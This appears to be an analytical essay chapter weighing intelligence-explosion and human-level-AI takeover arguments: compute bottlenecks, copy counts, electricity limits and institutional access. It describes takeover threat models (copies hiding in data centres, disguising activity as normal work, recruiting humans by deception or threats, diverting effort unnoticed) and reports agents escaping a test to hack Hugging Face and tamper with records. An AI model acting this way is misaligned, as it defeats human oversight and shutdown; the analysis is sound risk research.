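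## What do limits on experiments and slow research steps rule out?

The condition on *r* assumes that research speeds up whenever the number of researchers grows fast enough. At an AI company, though, a new idea is of little use until someone has tested it, often by training one model with the change and another without it. Testing takes computing power, and adding AI researchers doesn't give the company more chips. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and a large training run takes months no matter how many researchers there are.

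### How one slow step limits the whole

Thorstad illustrates the problem with an example based on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and leaves the other tenth unchanged. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the whole process would be only ten times as fast, so a ten-month project would still take one month. Making the nine-tenths a hundred times faster would already make the project about nine times as fast, so further speedups would add little.

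Limits on experiments and slow research steps are a strong objection to the singularity hypothesis, which requires acceleration to continue over many orders of magnitude. They count less against an intelligence explosion in the broader sense, because research that ran ten times as fast would fit ten years of progress into one.

The example also assumes that the slow tenth stays slow. If AI learned to do most of it, leaving only a hundredth of the process, the maximum speedup would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think "growth spurts" are likely for this reason. AI may rapidly improve the parts of research where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and progress may then stall on parts where checking takes many, such as designing new kinds of model. Some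 of the easy parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of computers?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. For labour and computing power, it is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. A farm that can easily replace workers with harvesters has a high elasticity. A taxi firm that needs one driver for each car has an elasticity near zero, and gains nothing from hiring more drivers without buying more cars. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

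AI researchers might be able to replace some experiments with thought, by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. If they can't, extra researchers will end up like drivers without cars. The usual formula for research effort *F* is

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, σ (sigma) is the elasticity and γ (gamma) is the weight given to compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows how many times research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no computers, if γ is 0.1.

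| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times as many | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 10,000 times as many | 10 | 4,000 | 8,100 |

The column for an elasticity of 0.5 reproduces Thorstad's example, with a limit of ten. The limit is lower if compute matters more. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give to compute, even infinitely many researchers would raise research effort by only 50%.

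Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion once AI systems can do all the research labour and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* still has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 3 when compute's weight, $\gamma$, is two-thirds. If it is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

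They estimated the elasticity from only 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they could compare the change in relative prices with the change in computing power per employee. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments near the scale of a company's largest models instead of raw computing power. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power, so the same chips can run fewer of them. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

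The right answer depends on whether experiments have to be near frontier scale. If an idea that works in a small model reliably works in a large one, researchers can test it with little compute. But some improvements, like the transformer, show their full value only at large scale. Better software doesn't solve this problem. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but it also improves the frontier model that the experiment has to match, so the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run stays the same.

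If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many, but it would get that gain only once. To escape the limit for good, researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict results for large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models and that more research could improve them, but they think only more data can settle the question.

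The existing data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity doesn't change, but it could change if the true ratio varied over the years.

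The near-zero estimate is especially weak. Fixing the ratio means assuming that each company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, even as each one became far more expensive. That assumption itself favours a low elasticity, because a company that buys the same number of experiments at any price appears unable to do without them. The high estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way. A shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion, but these numbers are weak evidence either way.

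### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Even with plenty of computers, research may have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. Models that count only total research labour leave out this problem, because they assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

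Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. Capability then improves 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. The figure for efficiency is 1.07, barely over the threshold of 1. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

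An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that drew their inputs from ranges of plausible values. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency progress, for example, run from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

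The capability estimate may be too generous. It assumes that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, although some short tasks take judgment that AI models lack, and it takes the spread of task lengths from 96 METR tasks rather than from a real laboratory's work. More importantly for the objection about experiments, Tadepalli's model includes computing power only for running AI researchers, so adding a shortage of experiment compute could only make explosions rarer in his simulations. But he also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over all research tasks, and including it could make explosions more common.

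Hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent an explosion if AI took them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), which models software and hardware research together. In its model, sufficiently fast automation of both could in principle trigger an explosion even if some tasks remained unautomated. The paper doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult.

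Physical work is an obvious possible bottleneck. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about the whole economy, considers whether general-purpose robotics could need so much more computation, data and research than easier tasks that the economy never grows explosively. It reports a largest plausible gap of about ten orders of magnitude in training computation between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation, and argues that better hardware and software would close even a gap that large fairly quickly. Robotics also matters less for an intelligence explosion driven by software, since most AI research happens on computers.

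Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI already speed up AI research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability. They find that making AI software three times as efficient adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, so seven points would nearly triple it. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, so seven points would less than double it.

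The feedback is therefore not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. Their calculation relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which vary a lot. In a METR survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff said that one of its models made them roughly four times as productive.

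### The wait between one system and the next

A better design can't help with the next round of research until someone has built the system. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one cycle of this loop takes the generation time. In equations like Bostrom's, every improvement feeds back into research at once.

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. For example, if the first round took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, all the rounds would be over within four years. Ord shows that this is impossible if the length of a round can't fall below some minimum, however large the improvement in each round. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more. If every round took three months, only four would fit into a year.

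But if each of the four rounds doubled the quality of the software, it would be sixteen times better after a year. Growth could be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady rate once that time could shrink no further, and finally level off.

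Some ways of improving AI take much longer per round than others. Redesigning the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Better methods for a model's initial training take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out of gains soon if the model itself doesn't change. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how much this would help.

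A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expected. It also makes the short end of Bostrom's range, where superintelligence arrives within minutes or days, hard to believe. It counts much less against an explosion that takes a year or two.

### Experiments use different computing power from finished systems

The experiment-compute objection concerns how fast developers can make better systems. The number of copies in the human-level argument depends instead on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished systems. An AI company that can't run enough experiments may have to wait for its next system, but it can keep running its current one.

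If experiments stopped being useful, a company might even run more copies, because it could switch some of the chips it had used for experiments to running copies for customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so there could be many chips to switch. Companies can also quickly change how they use computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started out tiny, and OpenAI was using more AI in its research rather than abandoning research. Still, the increase suggests that a shortage of useful experiments need not leave chips idle.

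Chan and colleagues think that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a leading developer's chips could run enough copies to match at least millions of top human researchers. If the pessimistic estimate is right and extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, most of those copies would have nothing useful to do in AI research. But there would be just as many of them, and they could still trade shares, write persuasive messages or search software for security flaws, none of which requires training a frontier model.

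Limits on experiments weaken Karnofsky's loop, as falling research productivity does, and they could delay the first human-level system if developers ran into them before building one. But the objection applies to progress with a fixed stock of chips. Companies can run more experiments as the total stock grows, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

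Whether hard-to-automate tasks count against human-level AI depends on why they are hard to automate. If AI can't judge which research directions are promising, it lacks an ability that some skilled remote workers have, so it isn't yet human-level in the sense used here. For as long as it lasted, that gap would count against both an intelligence explosion and catastrophe from human-level AI. If research is slow because someone has to install equipment or wait for a training run, the AI may still be human-level, since a human working remotely would face the same delay.

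An intelligence explosion could come before human-level AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Algorithms might improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at work that a computer can't easily check.

### Where trial and error limits the copies

The objection also applies to the human-level argument when the copies' plans depend on trial and error in the world. Copies trying to develop a new weapon or pathogen would need test results, just as AI researchers need experiments. A million copies could propose a million designs, but they would learn from only a hundred a month if that was all their laboratory could test. Adding copies might improve the choice of designs to test, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster.

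Slow feedback can also limit what the systems learn to do. AI has recently improved at mathematics and coding partly by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed, which works because a computer can check the results quickly. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on feedback that is slower, less reliable or more expensive. Overpowering humanity would be an extreme case, because the copies could practise parts of it, such as breaking into computers, but couldn't rehearse the whole thing and learn from their failures.

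Limits on experiments and slow research steps weaken the premise that the copies could overpower people, though mainly for plans that need new inventions. They affect hacking less, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Slow steps are also less of a problem for the human-level argument than for an explosion that has to happen within months. The copies could spend two years on a project as long as people didn't discover it and stop them.

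Slow physical steps don't always favour people, either. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Laboratory work might delay an attack by months, but producing and delivering a vaccine might delay the response for longer.

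## How many copies of a human-level system could be run, and what would they add up to?

A company that runs out of useful experiments can still use its chips to run the systems it already has. The number of copies it could run is roughly its available computing power divided by what one copy needs. Stewart Hunter and Taylor, in *Counting AGIs*, apply this formula to artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for human-level AI. They point out that the world would hardly change at first if each copy needed a lot of computing power, but hundreds of millions of copies might start work almost at once if each needed little.

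### Karnofsky's arithmetic

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky takes his numbers from Cotra's report on the computing power that human-level AI would need. He imagines a developer that finishes training the first such system around 2036. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run a single copy for

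$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\text{ seconds} \approx 300\text{ million years}$$

or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel.

The number is so large because training a system takes far more compute than running a copy of it. A person might study for twenty years and then work for forty, but in Karnofsky's example, the compute used to train the system once would be enough for 300 million years of work. Larger models don't necessarily change the number of copies, because a model ten times the size takes about ten times as much compute both to train on the same data and to run.

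This calculation does not assume that the system improves itself. It would hold even if the copies were no more capable at the end of the year than at the beginning, and even if the developer had stopped all research the day training finished.

Both inputs are guesses, however. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times as much as the report expects to be available in 2036. Both assumptions raise the number of copies. He says that using the report's central estimates throughout would make his case stronger, but human-level AI would then arrive later.

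The number of copies also depends on how long training takes. If it took a year, the computers used for training could then run 300 million copies at once. Finishing in three months would require computers four times as powerful, which could run more than a billion. The developer would also have to pay for electricity or rent again to run the copies. A company that had spent everything on training might struggle to pay, but investors who had funded a speculative training run would probably pay to use a system that worked.

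### What today's computers could run

Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2026 from computers that already exist. They count tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models wrote an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. This gives

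$$\frac{10^{13}\text{ tokens a day}}{5\times10^{5}\text{ tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a day's work taking ten times more or fewer tokens, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. But the average measures how much the models wrote during the test, and they might have to write much more to match a day of an expert's work.

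The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which gave a lower central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted this into human work in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. It needed between 100,000 and a million, which would make the same output equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

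A cruder check also gives a few million. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an Nvidia H100 chip takes about half an hour to do an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already solve. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI ran its models on computing power equal to about 480,000 H100s. Working around the clock, that many chips would do as much as roughly 3 million people working eight hours a day.

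These estimates show how much work the chips could do if a human-level system needed about as much computing power to run as current models. They don't imply that OpenAI could replace millions of employees today, because Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and many jobs include tasks that current AI can't do with any amount of computing power.

Karnofsky's number is much larger mainly because he assumes the developer has far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models performed about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. If each copy needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, that is enough for about 1.2 million copies working around the clock, equivalent to 3.5 million people working eight-hour days, which is close to the other estimates. His hypothetical developer has about 270 times as much computing power, if it spreads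 the 10<sup>30</sup> operations over a year. The report's central estimate of the computing power each copy needs is ten times higher than Karnofsky's, and at that level OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 copies.

### Would the copies rival humanity in numbers?

Karnofsky says that humanity has "a civilization-level problem" if the hostile population is comparable in size to the human one, or larger. The world has about 5 billion people of working age. Twenty million AI workers would be 0.4 percent of that, and 200 million would be 4 percent. Karnofsky's own figure of 300 million is 6 percent, which is too small to meet his standard, but he calls it a starting point and expects the number to reach billions.

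These estimates count only one company's computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. About 44 percent of OpenAI's share went to running models. If all the world's AI chips ran copies as efficiently as Chan and colleagues assume, they would amount to very roughly 300 to 450 million workers, or 6 to 9 percent of the working-age population. At the top of Chan and colleagues' range, the total would be 3 to 4.5 billion, which would meet Karnofsky's standard.

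The working-age population may be the wrong comparison, though, because most of those people are not soldiers, programmers or security specialists, and few could help stop a hostile AI system. Twenty million workers is several times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about one for every seven full-time workers in the United States.

In a small field, the copies could vastly outnumber the people. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total, not all of them researchers, so there would be 2,000 copies for each employee. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise expects automated researchers to outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after AI can do all the research. Even if the copies were few compared with humanity, they could still dominate a few important fields,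 and Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might greatly outnumber the people working on computer security.

### What if the first systems cost far more to run?

All the recent estimates assume that a human-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. This may well be wrong for the first such systems, because models often do better when they use more computing power to think for longer, try several approaches and check their answers. In the online discussion of *Counting AGIs*, one reader expected developers to reach the most powerful level of AI by using every such technique at once. These might include running millions of copies as a team. The whole team might then be the first human-level system, and it would be a mistake to count each copy as a separate worker.

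The table shows what happens if a human-level system costs a hundred times as much to run.

| Computers | Workers at the assumed running cost | Share of working-age population | Workers at 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's developer in 2036 | 300 million | 6% | 3 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 estimate | 7 million | 0.14% | 70,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026 estimate | 20 million | 0.4% | 200,000 |
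| All the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 | 300–450 million | 6–9% | 3–4.5 million |

Two hundred thousand skilled workers could still make an AI company far more productive. But working-age people would outnumber them 25,000 to one, so they would be too few to support an argument that relies on a hostile population having overwhelming numbers.

High running costs might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction would take between about eight months and about two years. Human researchers and chip makers achieved those reductions without an intelligence explosion.

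But those prices are for reaching a fixed level on a test, and the cost of finishing a real job may fall more slowly. If the price of a token falls to a tenth, but a system uses ten times as many tokens because it checks its work and starts again when it finds a mistake, the job costs the same as before. Failures also add to the cost. If half of all attempts fail, each finished job takes two attempts on average, and somebody has to work out which ones succeeded.

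### Who gets the computers?

The estimates for OpenAI also assume that every chip it uses for running models would run human-level workers. But OpenAI's computers already serve about a billion users as well as its own research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Demand need not limit the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same task, when it is able to, for $1 to $10. At such prices, many companies would want to use a human-level system. But the copies would then be busy with the companies' work. If 20 million copies could divert only 1 percent of their effort without anyone noticing, they would have the equivalent of 200,000 workers for their own plans, as many as if running costs were a hundred times higher but all their effort went to those plans.

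The developer could also rent more computers. In the discussion of *Counting AGIs*, a reader argued that a company whose systems could do any remote job would earn so much per chip that it could outbid everyone else and eventually run its systems on most of the world's computers. Another reader replied that the company would first have to find customers, and that cloud providers have contracts with other firms. One of the essay's authors agreed that long contracts would tie up some computing power, and said it wasn't obvious how quickly the developer could get more.

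The argument about outbidding is plausible, because an hour of skilled work is worth much more than an hour on the chip that could do it. That difference would shrink as millions of copies competed for the same jobs and pushed wages down. The developer's share of computing power would probably take months or years to grow, so the starting population is closer to what one company's computers can run than to what all the world's computers could.

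### Would the copies' work add up?

Even 20 million copies wouldn't necessarily achieve 20 million times as much as one, because they may duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows Bloom and colleagues in setting λ, the exponent that relates the number of researchers to research effort, at 3/4. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by 68 percent. If AI increased a company's research staff 2,000-fold, its research effort would grow only about 300-fold, leaving aside any shortage of computing power for experiments.

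Even that may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a team can always use more researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can work usefully in parallel at any given time. He imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times. A good simulator would let them test more ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first.

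Trammell points out that in AI research, more chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Better coordination methods, such as software for managing teams of AI agents, can let more researchers work together usefully, but developing those methods is itself research.

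The limit's effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast it rises. If it keeps pace with the growing number of AI researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or may not happen, even though research still goes faster than before. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a post about his research, quotes the underlying paper's proposal to study whether researchers could have made past improvements at the same time or had to make them one after another.

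This objection affects the human-level argument more for some tasks than for others. Twenty million copies could examine twenty million programs for security flaws, or write to twenty million people, but they couldn't negotiate one contract twenty million times faster. Making money falls in between. A few copies might earn a great deal by trading shares, but millions using the same strategy would compete away one another's profits.

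Trammell shares the worry that identical copies have the same blind spots. In his example, Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have. He considers the lack of variety a severe limitation today, but expects further training will eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams.

Copies have advantages over human teams. New copies start with everything the original learned, and copies can share code and records of experiments directly. Epoch AI adds that if millions of copies learned from their work and shared what they learned, they could gain knowledge much faster than people do. Trammell thinks these advantages could produce a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together.

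The estimates already include the advantage of working day and night, because they divide everything the computers can do in twenty-four hours by one person's working day. If each copy worked at human speed, an estimate of 20 million workers would mean fewer than 7 million copies running nonstop.

The number of copies also trades off against their speed. The same computing power could, in principle, run 20 million copies at human speed or a million at twenty times human speed. In practice, running a model faster usually takes more computing power per token, so there would be fewer than a million. The faster group would do no more work in total, but it would finish long chains of reasoning sooner, which helps when each step depends on the last. It would still wait just as long for an experiment to finish or a person to answer an email.

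### The starting population and later growth

In *How AI could take over the world*, a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. The first copies would need only computers and electricity to run.

But in Karnofsky's loop, the copies do research that makes room for more copies. That is a form of self-improvement even if no copy becomes more intelligent, so it depends on the returns to research effort. Growing from 20 million to 5 billion workers on the same chips would require about eight doublings of efficiency. That would take less than a year and a half with the optimistic research returns that Chan and colleagues use and a first doubling in 4.5 months, or almost fourteen years with returns of 0.5. If the first systems cost a hundred times as much to run, the starting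 population would be 200,000, and reaching 5 billion would take about nineteen months with the optimistic returns or around 140 years with returns of 0.5.

The population could also grow without the copies doing any research. Human researchers might keep making models cheaper to run, and Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money that pays for more hardware, though that growth depends on how quickly people can build chips and power stations. But an argument that needs billions of copies within a year or two probably still needs some source of rapid growth.

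How much the copies could invent also depends on continued growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year. It calculates that the decade would bring more than 300 years of technological progress at the usual pace, even after allowing for duplicated effort and for ideas becoming harder to find. But growth at that rate multiplies research effort almost ten million times in ten years. A population that stayed at 20 million would speed up research at first, but progress would then slow.

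## Would physical limits stop a large human-level population from overpowering people?

The first copies of a human-level system would run on chips that already exist. Adding many more takes mines, chip factories, data centres and power stations, and nobody can build those as quickly as they can copy software. A system without a body also can't load a lorry or repair a pump, so even millions of copies might fail to turn their skill at a computer into power over people.

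### How fast could the copies outgrow today's chips?

Thorstad counts mining, factory building, specialised equipment and energy supply among the bottlenecks to self-improvement. People may find ways to speed up each one, but he thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chan and colleagues agree that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, which is one reason they focus on an explosion driven by software.

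Physics also limits how much chips can improve. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, mainly because engineers kept making transistors smaller. Thorstad points out that the smallest are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes chips harder to power without overheating. Many of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

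This is a serious problem for anyone who expects chips to keep improving by orders of magnitude. It matters less for the number of copies, because a developer can run more of them by buying more chips of the same quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, a developer able to run 20 million workers today could run 5 billion, the world's working-age population, in a little over four and a half years. This assumes that the developer kept its share of the chips and that each copy needed as much computing power as before. Over several years, the copies could therefore rival humanity in number without an intelligence explosion or even any improvement in software.

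Growth at that rate may not last. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are already investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Going from 20 million AI workers to 5 billion takes 250 times as much computing power. Unless chips became far cheaper, investors would pay for that only if the AI workers earned a great deal.

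Electricity could be an even harder limit. Milkweed's crude estimate implies that 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do the work of about 3 million people. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, those chips would need about 0.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Five billion AI workers would need about 1,200 gigawatts, or around a third of the world's electricity. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the more generous estimates of what each chip can do would cut the figure several-fold. But if the first human-level systems used a hundred times as much electricity, 5 billion of them would need more than thirty times what the world generates.

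Faster technological progress might loosen these limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that it would probably also lead to explosive industrial growth. However, that argument depends on research speeding up enormously, so it doesn't support the claim that AI is dangerous without an intelligence explosion.

Physical limits are a good objection to any scenario where millions of AI copies become billions within a few months. They do less to prevent growth over several years, because the copies wouldn't have to build the data centres themselves. Companies would keep building them as long as the systems seemed useful and made money.

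### What could the copies do without bodies?

If the population stays in the millions, it becomes important to meet Thorstad's demand for a detailed account of how hacking, money, influence and access to weapons could add up to an existential catastrophe. Most of these abilities work only through other people. Stolen money is useful only while banks honour the transfer and sellers accept the payment. A persuasive message helps only if its reader can act on it. A hacked factory still needs workers to bring in materials, and they may notice that it is making the wrong thing. Human criminals have some of these abilities, and none has come close to taking over the world.

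Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay that the copies wouldn't need bodies if they could get people and machines to act for them. They might win human allies through persuasion, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, or pay for help with money they had earned. If companies and armies had already put AI systems in charge of vehicles, robots and weapons, the copies could use that equipment too. He offers these as speculative examples of how a conflict might go.

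Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers. If everyone could see that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could shut down or attack the places where most of the servers are. So the copies would need computers that people couldn't or wouldn't switch off, either because nobody knew what was running on them or because attacking them had become too dangerous. He thinks a modest amount of secure property could be enough, since a large population of copies takes up little space.

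The electricity needed makes this harder than he suggests. Even on the generous estimates, 20 million workers would need hundreds of thousands of chips and several hundred megawatts, about as much power as a city. A site that size is difficult to hide because it has power lines, cooling equipment and an owner. A thousand chips would be much easier to hide, but they would run between 6,000 and 40,000 workers. That many workers, about as many as a large company employs, could do a lot of harm, but they would be far fewer than the human population.

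Small groups of copies could hide, but a large population would have to run in data centres that people control. It could stay hidden only if people failed to notice what the copies were doing there. Karnofsky thinks this could happen, because the systems might find security holes in a company's servers and make their activity look like normal work. Whether he is right depends far more on how well people can monitor AI systems than on physical limits.

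According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents in July 2026 when the agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that today's systems can break into computers and try to hide it, but it does little to show that they could keep control of a data centre once its owners had decided to cut the power.

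The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, lists a lack of detailed threat modelling as one of the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Thorstad's demand is therefore still largely unmet. Karnofsky has shown that a lack of bodies doesn't guarantee safety, but not that a population of human-level systems would overpower people.

### Does power depend more on access than on intelligence?

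*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, summarizes their view that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power depends less on intelligence than on what people and institutions allow a system to do. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also distinguish progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of applications, and expect AI to affect the economy and society slowly.

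This view has a lot of merit. A mediocre general with an army has more power than a brilliant strategist locked in a room without a telephone. But this weakens the explosion argument more than the case for catastrophe from human-level AI, because the explosion argument relies on extreme intelligence to produce extreme power. If power comes mainly from access, a system in the general's position would be dangerous even if it were no smarter than people.

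The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the connected systems are (an energy grid or a bank, for example), the AI's access to the outside world (such as an internet connection), and its permissions (such as running code or making payments). A system that manages cloud servers has many more opportunities to copy itself to other computers than a customer service chatbot does.

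People can set all three, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The counterargument is that people will choose to hand over access because doing so gives them an advantage. A company that lets its AI system make purchases will move faster than a competitor that checks every order, and an army may fear that its enemy will automate first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that organisations may face pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, including limits on access.

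Giving people the job of controlling AI may not protect them much, either. A manager who has to approve ten thousand decisions a day will approve most of them without reading them. The same review describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Mislabelling data is very different from losing control of a power grid, but the experiment shows that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee they will check.

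Slow adoption would delay the danger but not necessarily prevent it. Even if companies took thirty years to put AI systems in charge of critical equipment, the systems would eventually have that access. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is most reassuring if institutions use the delay to decide what AI systems should never control, and keep to those limits even when competitors don't.

### Could AI systems survive without people?

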